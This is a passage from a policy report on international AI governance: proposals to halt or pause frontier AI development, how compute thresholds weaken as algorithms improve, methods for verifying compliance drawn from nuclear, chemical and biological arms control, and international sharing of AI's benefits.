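The evidence for the extinction risk is mostly expert opinion. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put it at around 10%, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. One objection is that AI could soon do much of the safety research, so a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be good enough at this research, or may not be trustworthy, and that relying on them would be an irresponsible gamble. Their reply doesn't show that the plan would fail, and they concede that it might work if the people carrying it out were cautious.

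People can also agree that the risk is serious and still oppose a halt. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that AI has great benefits, that authoritarian states must not build it first, and that developers can build it safely. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether developers can reduce the risk while they keep building.

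Scher and colleagues argue that halting development would be much harder if governments waited for clearer evidence of danger, as many people would prefer. Barnett (2026) develops this point in *The Closing Window*. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so a government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Inspectors would then have to watch small clusters all over the world. This is the draft's best argument, and it should matter even to people who think extinction is unlikely. However, stopping early would mean banning many models that would have been harmless.

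By the same argument, the draft could go out of date. It allows existing models to keep running on the assumption that none of them is catastrophically dangerous or can automate AI research. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that AI could not yet build its own successor without human help, but might be able to in the near future. Once AI could do that, a halt would have to restrict the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

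The research ban is probably the hardest part to defend, and Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". But they argue that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold each year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut it about sevenfold. Enforcement is a worry because a few people with an idea can do research. Scher and colleagues respond that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so interviews and whistleblowers could expose a secret programme. Barnett, who also worked on the draft, acknowledges that these methods would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research.

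The draft estimates that an American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US–China halt without other countries might last a couple of years. The usual objection is that governments won't agree. The draft concedes that the political will does not exist, but it predicts that leaders who understood the danger would act, and it proposes starting with transparency measures. It would also let American and Chinese inspectors veto the other country's medium-sized training runs, and it acknowledges that the US would give up its lead. Understanding the danger may not be enough, because Washington would have to value safety above that lead and Beijing would have to let American inspectors into its data centres.

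The limits would also give governments new powers to track chips and researchers, which an authoritarian state could abuse. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because it could leave control of superintelligence with perhaps one to ten people. That argument is weaker if superintelligence is decades away, because the surveillance would start at once and the benefit would come much later. Scher and colleagues also reply to those who would rather build defences that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may always be cheaper than the defence.

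### Halts with a condition attached

A government that won't stop AI development now might promise to stop if a specified event occurs. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes a scheme for companies in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work, other developers are told and pause related work, and all resume only after meeting safety thresholds. A treaty could make such a scheme mandatory and require governments to enforce it.

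A promise to pause AI development when a warning appears is easier to sign because it restricts nothing until then. It works only if the warning comes before the harm, everyone recognises it, and there is still time to stop. All three are doubtful. A company with billions of dollars at stake will question the test, and a failed test means that the dangerous model already exists. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a partial remedy in her plan for a government-led project. Staff would have to report a capability well before it reached the level that triggers a pause, and the project would have to make a positive argument for safety before each new stage. The second requirement moves the burden of proof to the developer, but officials would still have to judge the argument. Lifland thinks such contested judgements are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment.

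Other proposals depend on what rival governments do. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group for which Lifland writes, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States and China negotiate a longer slowdown. The pause would buy time and show China that the United States is serious. Under his plan, if China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume work as slowly as they could without losing the race.

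The United States risks losing its lead during the talks. Wang estimated that lead at six to nine months, and the Baruch Plan took six months just to reach a vote in the UN commission. Lifland argues that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than any American lead, so the United States probably needs a deal with China anyway.

A halt would be safer for the leading country if the treaty took effect only after every major AI power had ratified it. No government would then have to hold back alone while it waited for the others. In an assurance game, this removes much of the fear that leads both sides to race. But development would continue at full speed until the last ratification, and any required country could block the halt or demand major concessions for joining.

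### How a fixed threshold decays

A compute threshold gets weaker over time because developers learn to do more with the same amount of compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $r$ each year, a capability that needs $C_0$ today will need

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{r^t}$$

after $t$ years. For Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. Over three years that is $13^3$, or about 2,200-fold. If training compute followed the same path, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP in late 2029 could produce a model that would take $2.2 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP today. A threshold meant to keep models well below the frontier of 2026 would by then permit models beyond it.

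The 13-fold figure does not directly apply to a treaty limit, because it measures the price of running models and a treaty would limit the compute used to train them. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept smaller profits, and neither changes how many FLOP a training run needs. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used a different method and found that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year, but that the cost of a completed task had stopped falling because newer models generate more text while reasoning.

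Direct estimates for training vary even more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds a median of about tenfold but describes its method as quite unreliable. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | What $10^{24}$ FLOP could do after three years, in today's FLOP | Time for 16 H100s to match a model that takes $10^{24}$ FLOP today |
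|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ | 27 days |
| 6-fold | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, upper end | $2.2 \times 10^{26}$ | 3 days |
| 10-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | $10^{27}$ | 18 hours |
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye, if training followed prices | $2.2 \times 10^{27}$ | 8 hours |
| 60-fold | Barnett, highest estimate cited | $2.2 \times 10^{29}$ | 5 minutes |

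Even at the slowest of these rates, within three years a cluster exempt from registration could do in a month what now takes it two years. That would undo much of the MIRI draft's chip rule, so the draft also restricts research.

A cap on compute might slow the algorithmic progress that makes the cap less effective over time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress may come from growth in compute, because some innovations help mainly at large scale. If so, progress would slow once compute stopped growing. But a cap would also give every laboratory a strong reason to look for methods that save compute. All the published rates of progress come from years without a cap, so nobody knows which effect would be larger.

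The parties could also keep lowering the threshold. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change it immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve. If either government benefited from the looser limit, it could let the change lapse by withholding approval.

Another approach is to limit a measured result. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not cross each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. A more efficient algorithm can keep a model under a FLOP threshold, but it lowers the loss and so brings the model closer to this kind of limit. Progress can speed up suddenly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in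 pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal on Anthropic's behalf but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a company could stop at the agreed loss and still make its model far more capable. Governments would also need a shared test text that no developer had trained on, whereas OpenAI measured its loss on its own code.

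### What a short pause buys

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It did so mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to the announcement quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

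Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is much smaller than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues, so the delayed model can start from better methods. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, since six weeks is a long time to give a competitor even if the delay barely postpones dangerous capabilities.

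Waiting periods seem to do better. Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. In the same forecasting model, this rule would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks if it stayed in force throughout. Amodei has suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians from one group's model, with wide uncertainty, and those for the legal waiting period assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

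A pause in one stage of development can cost a company a lot while barely delaying dangerous AI. A short pause can still be worthwhile if the developer uses it to fix a known weakness, such as poor security, but it would not give two governments enough time to negotiate a treaty.

### What older treaties could count

The Cold War's nuclear limits mostly applied to things that the other side could detect or count. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Tests in the open air scatter radioactive debris that other countries can collect, while a small underground test could pass for an earthquake. The treaty reduced fallout much more than it slowed the arms race, because both superpowers moved their testing underground and kept developing new warheads.

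The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) led to a 1972 freeze on the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Satellites could count silos and missile submarines, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. The agreement did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry. The United States was already fitting missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets, and the Soviet Union followed, so both arsenals grew under the freeze. A compute threshold has the same weakness, because it fixes the number of FLOP while developers keep getting more capability from each FLOP.

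Arms control eventually limited nuclear warheads themselves. The START treaty of 1991 allowed each side 6,000 warheads, counted by agreed rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. An equivalent limit on AI capability may never be possible, because capability has no natural unit. Before a model is trained, nobody can say with confidence what it will be able to do. After training, it can become more capable with better tools, more time to reason or a little extra training. Models, unlike warheads, can also be copied in minutes.

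Chips are the part of AI development most like missile silos in arms control, because governments can find and count them. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be very difficult to locate. Counting chips could therefore support a limit on the largest training runs now. As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, developers will be able to train one on a cluster small enough to hide.

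## Verifying compliance

Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. It differs from transparency, which is how much a government or company lets others see, whether or not it has promised anything. Anthropic and OpenAI were being transparent when they published their safety frameworks in 2023, but publication didn't show that they followed them. Verification also differs from enforcement, which is what the other parties do about a violation. In nuclear diplomacy, different bodies do these two jobs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does the checking and reports apparent violations to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council.

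Checking a rule on AI would usually start with a declaration, in which a government lists its large data centres and says what they have been doing. Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's job into four questions:

- Did the declared work really happen as described?
- Did that work obey the rules?
- Did the declared data centres do anything else?
- Are there any undeclared data centres?

A government that wants to cheat will do so where inspection is weakest, so strong checks on three of the inspector's four questions achieve little if the check on the fourth is weak.

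### Why governments refuse inspectors

Two rivals could often save money by keeping the same balance of power with fewer weapons, but they seldom do so. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse unrestricted inspections because of a transparency–security trade-off, in which inspectors who can catch cheating also learn things that would help a rival in a war or an arms race. They find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because states could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

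In their model, state B could secretly build a weapon, and state A wants to prevent it. In each period B can pay a cost $k$ for a chance $\lambda$ of success. If A catches B trying, or B succeeds, the deal ends. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, B can be expected to keep the deal only if

$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ \ge\ \lambda G - k$$

Here $\tau$ is the chance that A detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded, $S$ is what the deal saves the two sides together, and $G$ is how much better off B would be with the weapon than if A caught and punished it. Suppose $S$ is 20, $G$ is 60 and $k$ is 1. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, A needs to detect at least 17% of attempts, and if the chance is 30%, at least 79%. A therefore needs to monitor much more closely when B can build the weapon quickly.

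This sets a minimum for how much A must see, but there is also a maximum that B can safely show. The more B reveals, the better A would do by breaking the deal and attacking, and past some point B can't trust A to resist. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible. If revealing more didn't make B more vulnerable, there would be no maximum, and in the model the two states could always make a deal, however tempting the weapon.

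The great powers' treaties between the world wars fit this account. They limited battleships, which spies and newspapers could count during construction, but failed to limit armies and aircraft, where verification would have required inspectors. British officials opposed inspection partly because it would have revealed how far the country's stocks of war material had fallen.

The trade-off can also become less severe. In the early 1980s American negotiators proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles provided for more limited inspections. At one Soviet plant, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

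Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, and Coe and Vaynman's cases don't fully separate the two explanations. An official who dislikes a treaty for other reasons can object that inspectors are spies. Soviet political leaders eventually decided that their generals were objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

AI agreements are hard to verify because inspectors need detailed access that states have reason to refuse. Chips that train a banned model look just like chips that serve ordinary customers, so inspectors need more access to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general dilemma in *Dual Use Deception*: states want to limit a technology's military use without losing its civilian value. The machines an inspector would want to examine also hold model weights and training code, which are worth stealing. Much of the research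 on verifying AI agreements looks for a method that, like the sensor used in missile inspections, answers one question and reveals little else.

### A large training run, seen from outside

The number of chips that a training run needs is

$$N = \frac{C}{r\,t}$$

where $C$ is the total compute, $r$ is the rate at which each chip does useful work and $t$ is the length of the run. Suppose a developer wants to complete $10^{26}$ FLOP in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, on chips that each deliver about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. The run needs about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they draw about 45 megawatts.

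| Size of run | Chips needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{27}$ FLOP | 320,000 | 450 MW |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 320 | 0.45 MW |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the smallest data centre that satellites can find at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Above that size, a data centre usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd beside such a small building. At a tenth of that size, it can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

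Satellites can therefore easily detect a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, but a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft treaty, is far too small for them to detect. The 10-megawatt detection threshold comes from a single study, in which an image classifier found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Four misses are weak evidence for a threshold, and intelligence agencies can probably detect smaller sites.

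But nobody was trying to hide the sites in that study. A government could spread the $10^{26}$ run over two years, using only about 4,000 chips and 5.5 megawatts, or split it among ten sites of 4.5 megawatts each. Scher and Thiergart expect training across distant sites to become practical, and note that a government determined to cheat could easily afford even a 30% increase in cost. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips whose owners have taken trouble to conceal them.

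Electricity records have the same weakness. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A utility company would notice a load of 45 megawatts, though a foreign government would need the utility's cooperation to see the records. A load of half a megawatt would be hard to pick out among the utility's many commercial customers.

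Remote monitoring requires countries to give up little secrecy, because they already photograph each other from space. It can show that somebody has built a large, power-hungry building with a lot of cooling. It can't reliably show whether the building contains AI chips, and it can't show whether those chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. It can give inspectors a list of places to visit if the cap on compute is high, but it is of very little help if the cap is low.

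### Finding and counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart estimated in late 2024 how long the main verification methods would take to prepare. They assumed that governments badly wanted an agreement to work, so their estimates leave out most of the political difficulty. The secrecy ratings below are rough judgements based on their analysis and that of Baker and colleagues.

| Method | What it can detect | Cost in secrecy | Time to prepare |
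|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large, undeclared data centres | Very low | Under a year |
| Chip registry | Chips that have gone missing | Low to moderate | Under a year |
| On-site inspection | Missing, extra or altered chips | Moderate | Under a year; up to two for continuous monitoring |
| Network limits | Links that would allow a large training run | Low to moderate | Under a year |
| Re-running recorded work | False accounts of what chips did | High without a trusted facility | One to five years |
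| Hardware-based guarantees | Forbidden or undeclared computation | Low if secure, very high if not | Two to five years |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything the staff know about | Moderate | Under a year |

A chip registry records who owns each advanced chip and where it is. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses an international registry. New chips would be relatively easy to register because a few companies dominate the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could follow new chips from a few factories to the data centres that use them.

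Older chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If a government had secretly gathered 100,000 chips as good as those in the example, it could complete a $10^{26}$ run in about a month. A registry would prevent that stock from growing, but it couldn't find chips hidden before the agreement began.

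The registry itself is sensitive, since an attacker could use a list of data centres to choose targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

Chips could also report their own location. Servers at known places would send a chip a signal and time its reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to identify itself, because anyone who extracts the key can have another device answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart thought a secure version would take two to four years.

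On-site inspection can start with much simpler tools. Inspectors count the chips, compare serial numbers with the registry, and install cameras and monitored exits so that nothing leaves between visits. They can check a random sample rather than every chip. Suppose a site declares 32,000 chips and has secretly moved 1% of them off-site, which is enough for a $10^{24}$ FLOP run in 90 days. If the inspectors choose 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

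*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but warns that it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. The strictest kind of audit, which includes taking sample chips apart and watching constantly for deception, isn't yet feasible. Inspectors also get close to sensitive equipment, and Scher and Thiergart advise governments to keep AI data centres away from military bases and from computers used for other purposes. This is far cheaper to arrange before a site is built, when it costs almost nothing, than afterwards, when it is very expensive.

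### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to check that the chips aren't training a forbidden model. The least intrusive method is to limit the connections between chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model. A chip used to answer users' questions mostly sends and receives text, which is far less data. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones to everything else. They would need to see the cables and networking equipment but not the code.

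At the speeds in the example, a single pod with no outside connection would need about 62 years for a $10^{26}$ FLOP run but only seven and a half months for a $10^{24}$ FLOP run, so the method suits a high cap. Slow links would also hamper some permitted uses, such as generating video, and better distributed training methods could make the limits useless.

Inspectors can also check the operator's records. The data centre saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data and settings. Inspectors pick random segments of the training run, repeat them and see whether they get nearly the same result. This needs far less compute than repeating the whole run. It also shows more than a network limit can, including what data the developer used.

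Checking computations by re-running them requires access to the model's weights and code. Baker and colleagues suggest re-running them in a facility where the inspecting side supplies and secures the computers, while the inspected side controls everything that leaves the building. Nobody has yet shown that this arrangement could withstand two hostile intelligence services. A dishonest operator might also forge records that appear to pass the test.

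Accurate records of one run don't prove that the chips did nothing else. To check for other computation, inspectors would compare the declared work with what the chips could have done, perhaps by measuring their power use. The comparison is imprecise, partly because chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a developer might declare $10^{25}$ FLOP when the chips had performed 50% more. Even if inspectors could account for 95% of a 32,000-chip site's capacity, the other 5% would amount to $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in 90 days. That error would be tolerable under a cap of $10^{26}$ FLOP, but it is five times the MIRI draft's limit of $10^{24}$.

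Recording the traffic between machines would make compliance easier to verify. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would tap the data entering and leaving a cluster and keep evidence for later checks. The design is schematic, so someone still has to build the device and have experts try to defeat it.

Hardware-based guarantees would build compliance checks into the equipment. In one version, engineers would put a small secure processor next to each AI chip and seal both in an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could log the chip's work, control which other chips it communicates with, or prevent it from running anything without a valid licence. In principle, inspectors would learn only whether the chip's use had complied with the rules.

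Verification then depends on whether both governments trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of their study of these guarantees, propose that rivals design it together and justify each choice, or that each bloc supply its own processor and the two check each other. They also recommend taking apart a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 sabotaged devices. That would help deter large-scale sabotage, but someone trying to steal a model might need to compromise only one device.

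Existing chips probably aren't secure enough. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting data during computation. They calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Engineers could instead attach monitoring devices to some chips already in use, but these have to infer what a chip is doing from outside, which is less precise than using security features built into the chip. A licence system would let whoever controlled it switch off another country's AI. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would reduce that danger but would let a violator's allies block one.

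### People who know

Secret projects need staff, who could reveal them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, excluding most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. An agreement could protect and reward people who report violations, and give inspectors the right to interview staff somewhere safe. These methods need no new technology, and they can expose a hidden site or a forged record as easily as a forbidden model.

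The reliability of whistleblowers and interviews is hard to judge, because a government can choose a small team, watch it closely and threaten the families of anyone who talks. Scher and Thiergart suggest guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers, which would help those who could leave the country. Interviews can also expose secrets, since a researcher who explains why a project is legal may reveal how it works.

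National intelligence agencies would look for violations with or without an agreement. Inspectors can use a tip from one of them to decide where to go, but the agency may not want to reveal how it knows, and other governments may not believe the tip.

### Nuclear safeguards before and after Iraq

The IAEA's safeguards were designed mainly to detect whether a country was diverting declared nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors checked the accounts, measured samples, and used seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. Iraq accepted these safeguards, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha. These routine inspections dealt with declared material and did not uncover Iraq's large secret programme to enrich uranium, even though some of the work took place at Tuwaitha. Inspectors with much broader powers discovered the programme after the Gulf War of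 1991.

The agency then changed what it looked for. Its board reaffirmed the agency's right to request special inspections of undeclared sites, and the agency began using satellite images and intelligence from member states. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, under which countries declare much more of their nuclear industry and admit inspectors to more places at short notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of enriched uranium. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary.

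The reforms improved detection. In 1992 the agency's samples showed that North Korea had given a false account of its plutonium, but the next year North Korea refused a special inspection and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2003 dust from an Iranian workshop contained traces of undeclared highly enriched uranium, but an Iranian opposition group, not inspectors, had publicly exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz the year before. AI inspectors would have no equivalent of the dust, because a training run leaves no physical trace on a chip that reveals what the chip computed.

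Iraq also shows how inspections can mislead even when inspectors have broad powers. By 1996 it had suspended its banned programmes, but it continued to obstruct visits, especially to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that protected him. Coe and Vaynman argue that he was more worried about being killed than about inspectors finding weapons. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. The same misunderstanding could arise if AI inspectors also worked for a rival's intelligence service.

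### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has the most extensive inspections of any treaty that bans a whole class of weapons. Its inspectors watched members destroy their stocks, and by July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes that members had declared. They also visit ordinary chemical plants, where companies may cover unrelated equipment and inspectors can set their instruments to report only the chemicals relevant to the treaty. This arrangement is close to what researchers want from a trusted AI facility, and it has worked in a commercial industry with many trade secrets.

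Undeclared weapons were the weak point of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as they had been for the early nuclear safeguards. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. Russia finished destroying its declared stock that year. A few months later, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in England with a Soviet-designed nerve agent, and Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years, and governments' reluctance to use this right may limit its value as a deterrent.

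The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but does not provide for inspections. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians, yet around the time the treaty took effect in 1975 it was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but lacked proof, and they learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

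So many people kept the secret for so long that hopes for whistleblowers should be modest. Governments later spent six years negotiating an inspection system for the treaty. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. By that argument, the draft was both below Coe and Vaynman's floor and above their ceiling.

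A ban on biological weapons was harder to verify than a ban on chemical ones, partly because a small laboratory can do forbidden work that looks like medical research, whereas a militarily useful chemical arsenal usually takes up a lot of space. In that respect, a $10^{26}$ FLOP training run is more like a chemical arsenal, and a $10^{24}$ FLOP run is more like a biological laboratory.

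## Benefit-sharing: what can be shared, and why governments would share it

Most countries could not train a frontier model even if nobody tried to stop them, so limits and inspections would affect them little. Their governments care more about how much of AI's benefit will reach their people, and who will control it. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) define benefit-sharing as efforts to widen or speed up other countries' access to AI's economic and social benefits.

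The word "efforts" separates benefit-sharing from ordinary trade. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions in Kenya at its usual price is trading, but if somebody subsidises those subscriptions so that poorer Kenyans can afford them, that is benefit-sharing. Foreign aid overlaps with benefit-sharing when it funds AI, such as software that reads chest X-rays, whereas a grant for mosquito nets is only aid. Publishing a model's weights is harder to classify, because the benefits spread even though the developer may be trying to win customers or hurt a competitor. A useful test is whether the recipient would have got the same thing as soon and as cheaply without the effort. By that test, much of what governments now call benefit-sharing is at least partly ordinary trade.

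### What can be shared

Development resources are what a country needs to build or adapt its own AI: compute, skilled people, data, and knowledge of training methods. Governments could pool compute, as European states pooled money for the physics laboratory CERN, or pay for developers' time on cloud computers. One resource is often of little use without the others. A country with chips also needs engineers, for example, and Dennis and colleagues cite a finding that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022.

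Access means letting people use models that others have built, through an app, a paid API, or downloaded weights. A government can subsidise access or lend foreign buyers the money to pay for it, and a company can charge less in poorer countries.

Financial proceeds are a share of the money AI makes. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, companies would promise now to give away part of any future profits above a very high threshold. A government could also tax AI profits and spend more on foreign aid, or an international fund could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. Recipients can spend the money on whatever they need most, but it gives them no say in how AI develops.

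### How the motive shapes the request

Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind calls for benefit-sharing: economic growth, technological self-determination and strategic advantage.

A government that mainly wants growth will ask for whatever raises incomes or improves services soonest. For a country with unconnected rural clinics, that may be a mobile phone mast. Who owns the AI model matters little, as long as it is cheap and works in the local language. But a country whose call centres lose their customers to AI would gain little from cheaper access to the same AI, and might reasonably ask for money instead.

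Self-determination means being able to develop, adopt and regulate technology without undue outside control. A government with this motive wants model weights it can keep, chips in its own territory and engineers who stay in the country. India's national AI programme builds applications on open models partly for this reason. The United Arab Emirates has bought chips and sought a role in writing the rules. It joined Pax Silica early and proposed a system for tracking where American chips are and who uses them, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*.

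Strategic advantage mainly motivates the countries that share. William Kimmitt, an American trade official, said in a statement from the International Trade Administration that the US export programme would help ensure that the world's AI infrastructure is "built on American technology, standards, and values". *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported that another official called AI exports a race that America has to win. A government that thinks this way will want buyers to depend on it, even though that dependence worries them, so it will prefer to supply complete systems that bring them back for upgrades.

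### What is on offer now

The American AI Exports Program promotes "full-stack" packages, which combine chips, data, models, cybersecurity and applications. Groups of companies had submitted 78 proposals by July 2026 (International Trade Administration, 2026), and in November the Commerce Department chose 33 groups (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Chosen packages may get help from American diplomats, priority in export licensing and referrals for federal financing, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The programme excludes Chinese companies and technology (Simpson Thacher, 2026, *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program*). The packages are for sale, so only the financing and the faster licences could count as benefit-sharing.

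The largest transfers have gone to rich Gulf states. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approval for one company in each country to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips. That is enough to complete a $10^{26}$ FLOP training run in well under 90 days. In November 2026, a deal with Qatar allowed exports worth tens of billions of dollars, according to the department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

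The Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which the United States and 34 other countries signed at the Pax Silica summit in June, offers less. The signatories commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). So a country that signs is mainly making a promise about its own laws. Tanner and colleagues report that the State Department expects to fund three Pax Silica projects at $1 million to $50 million each, starting with a system to speed shipments of chips and minerals through Panama. That could help Panama's ports, but it would mostly serve the supply chain. Bean views the initiative favourably in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, but notes criticism that it is non-binding and centred on the United States.

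China contributes mainly through its open models, but it also offers training. In 2024 it promised to hold ten AI courses and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025. The action plan it released in Shanghai in July 2026 covers eight areas of cooperation, including computing and open-source development, and came with a collection of successful AI projects from more than 20 countries. China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization could also channel such help.

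UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a global fund to build AI capacity in developing countries. In February 2026 he set a target of $3 billion, a fraction of the value of the Qatar deal. At the Geneva meeting in July, he also called for "locked-in access" for developing countries, but Tanner and colleagues mention no pledge to the fund in their account of the meeting. Earlier pledges were much smaller. The United States announced a $100 million partnership for capacity-building and access in 2024, and Britain, Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation put together a similar sum for Africa the year before.

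| Offer | Use | Ownership | Influence |
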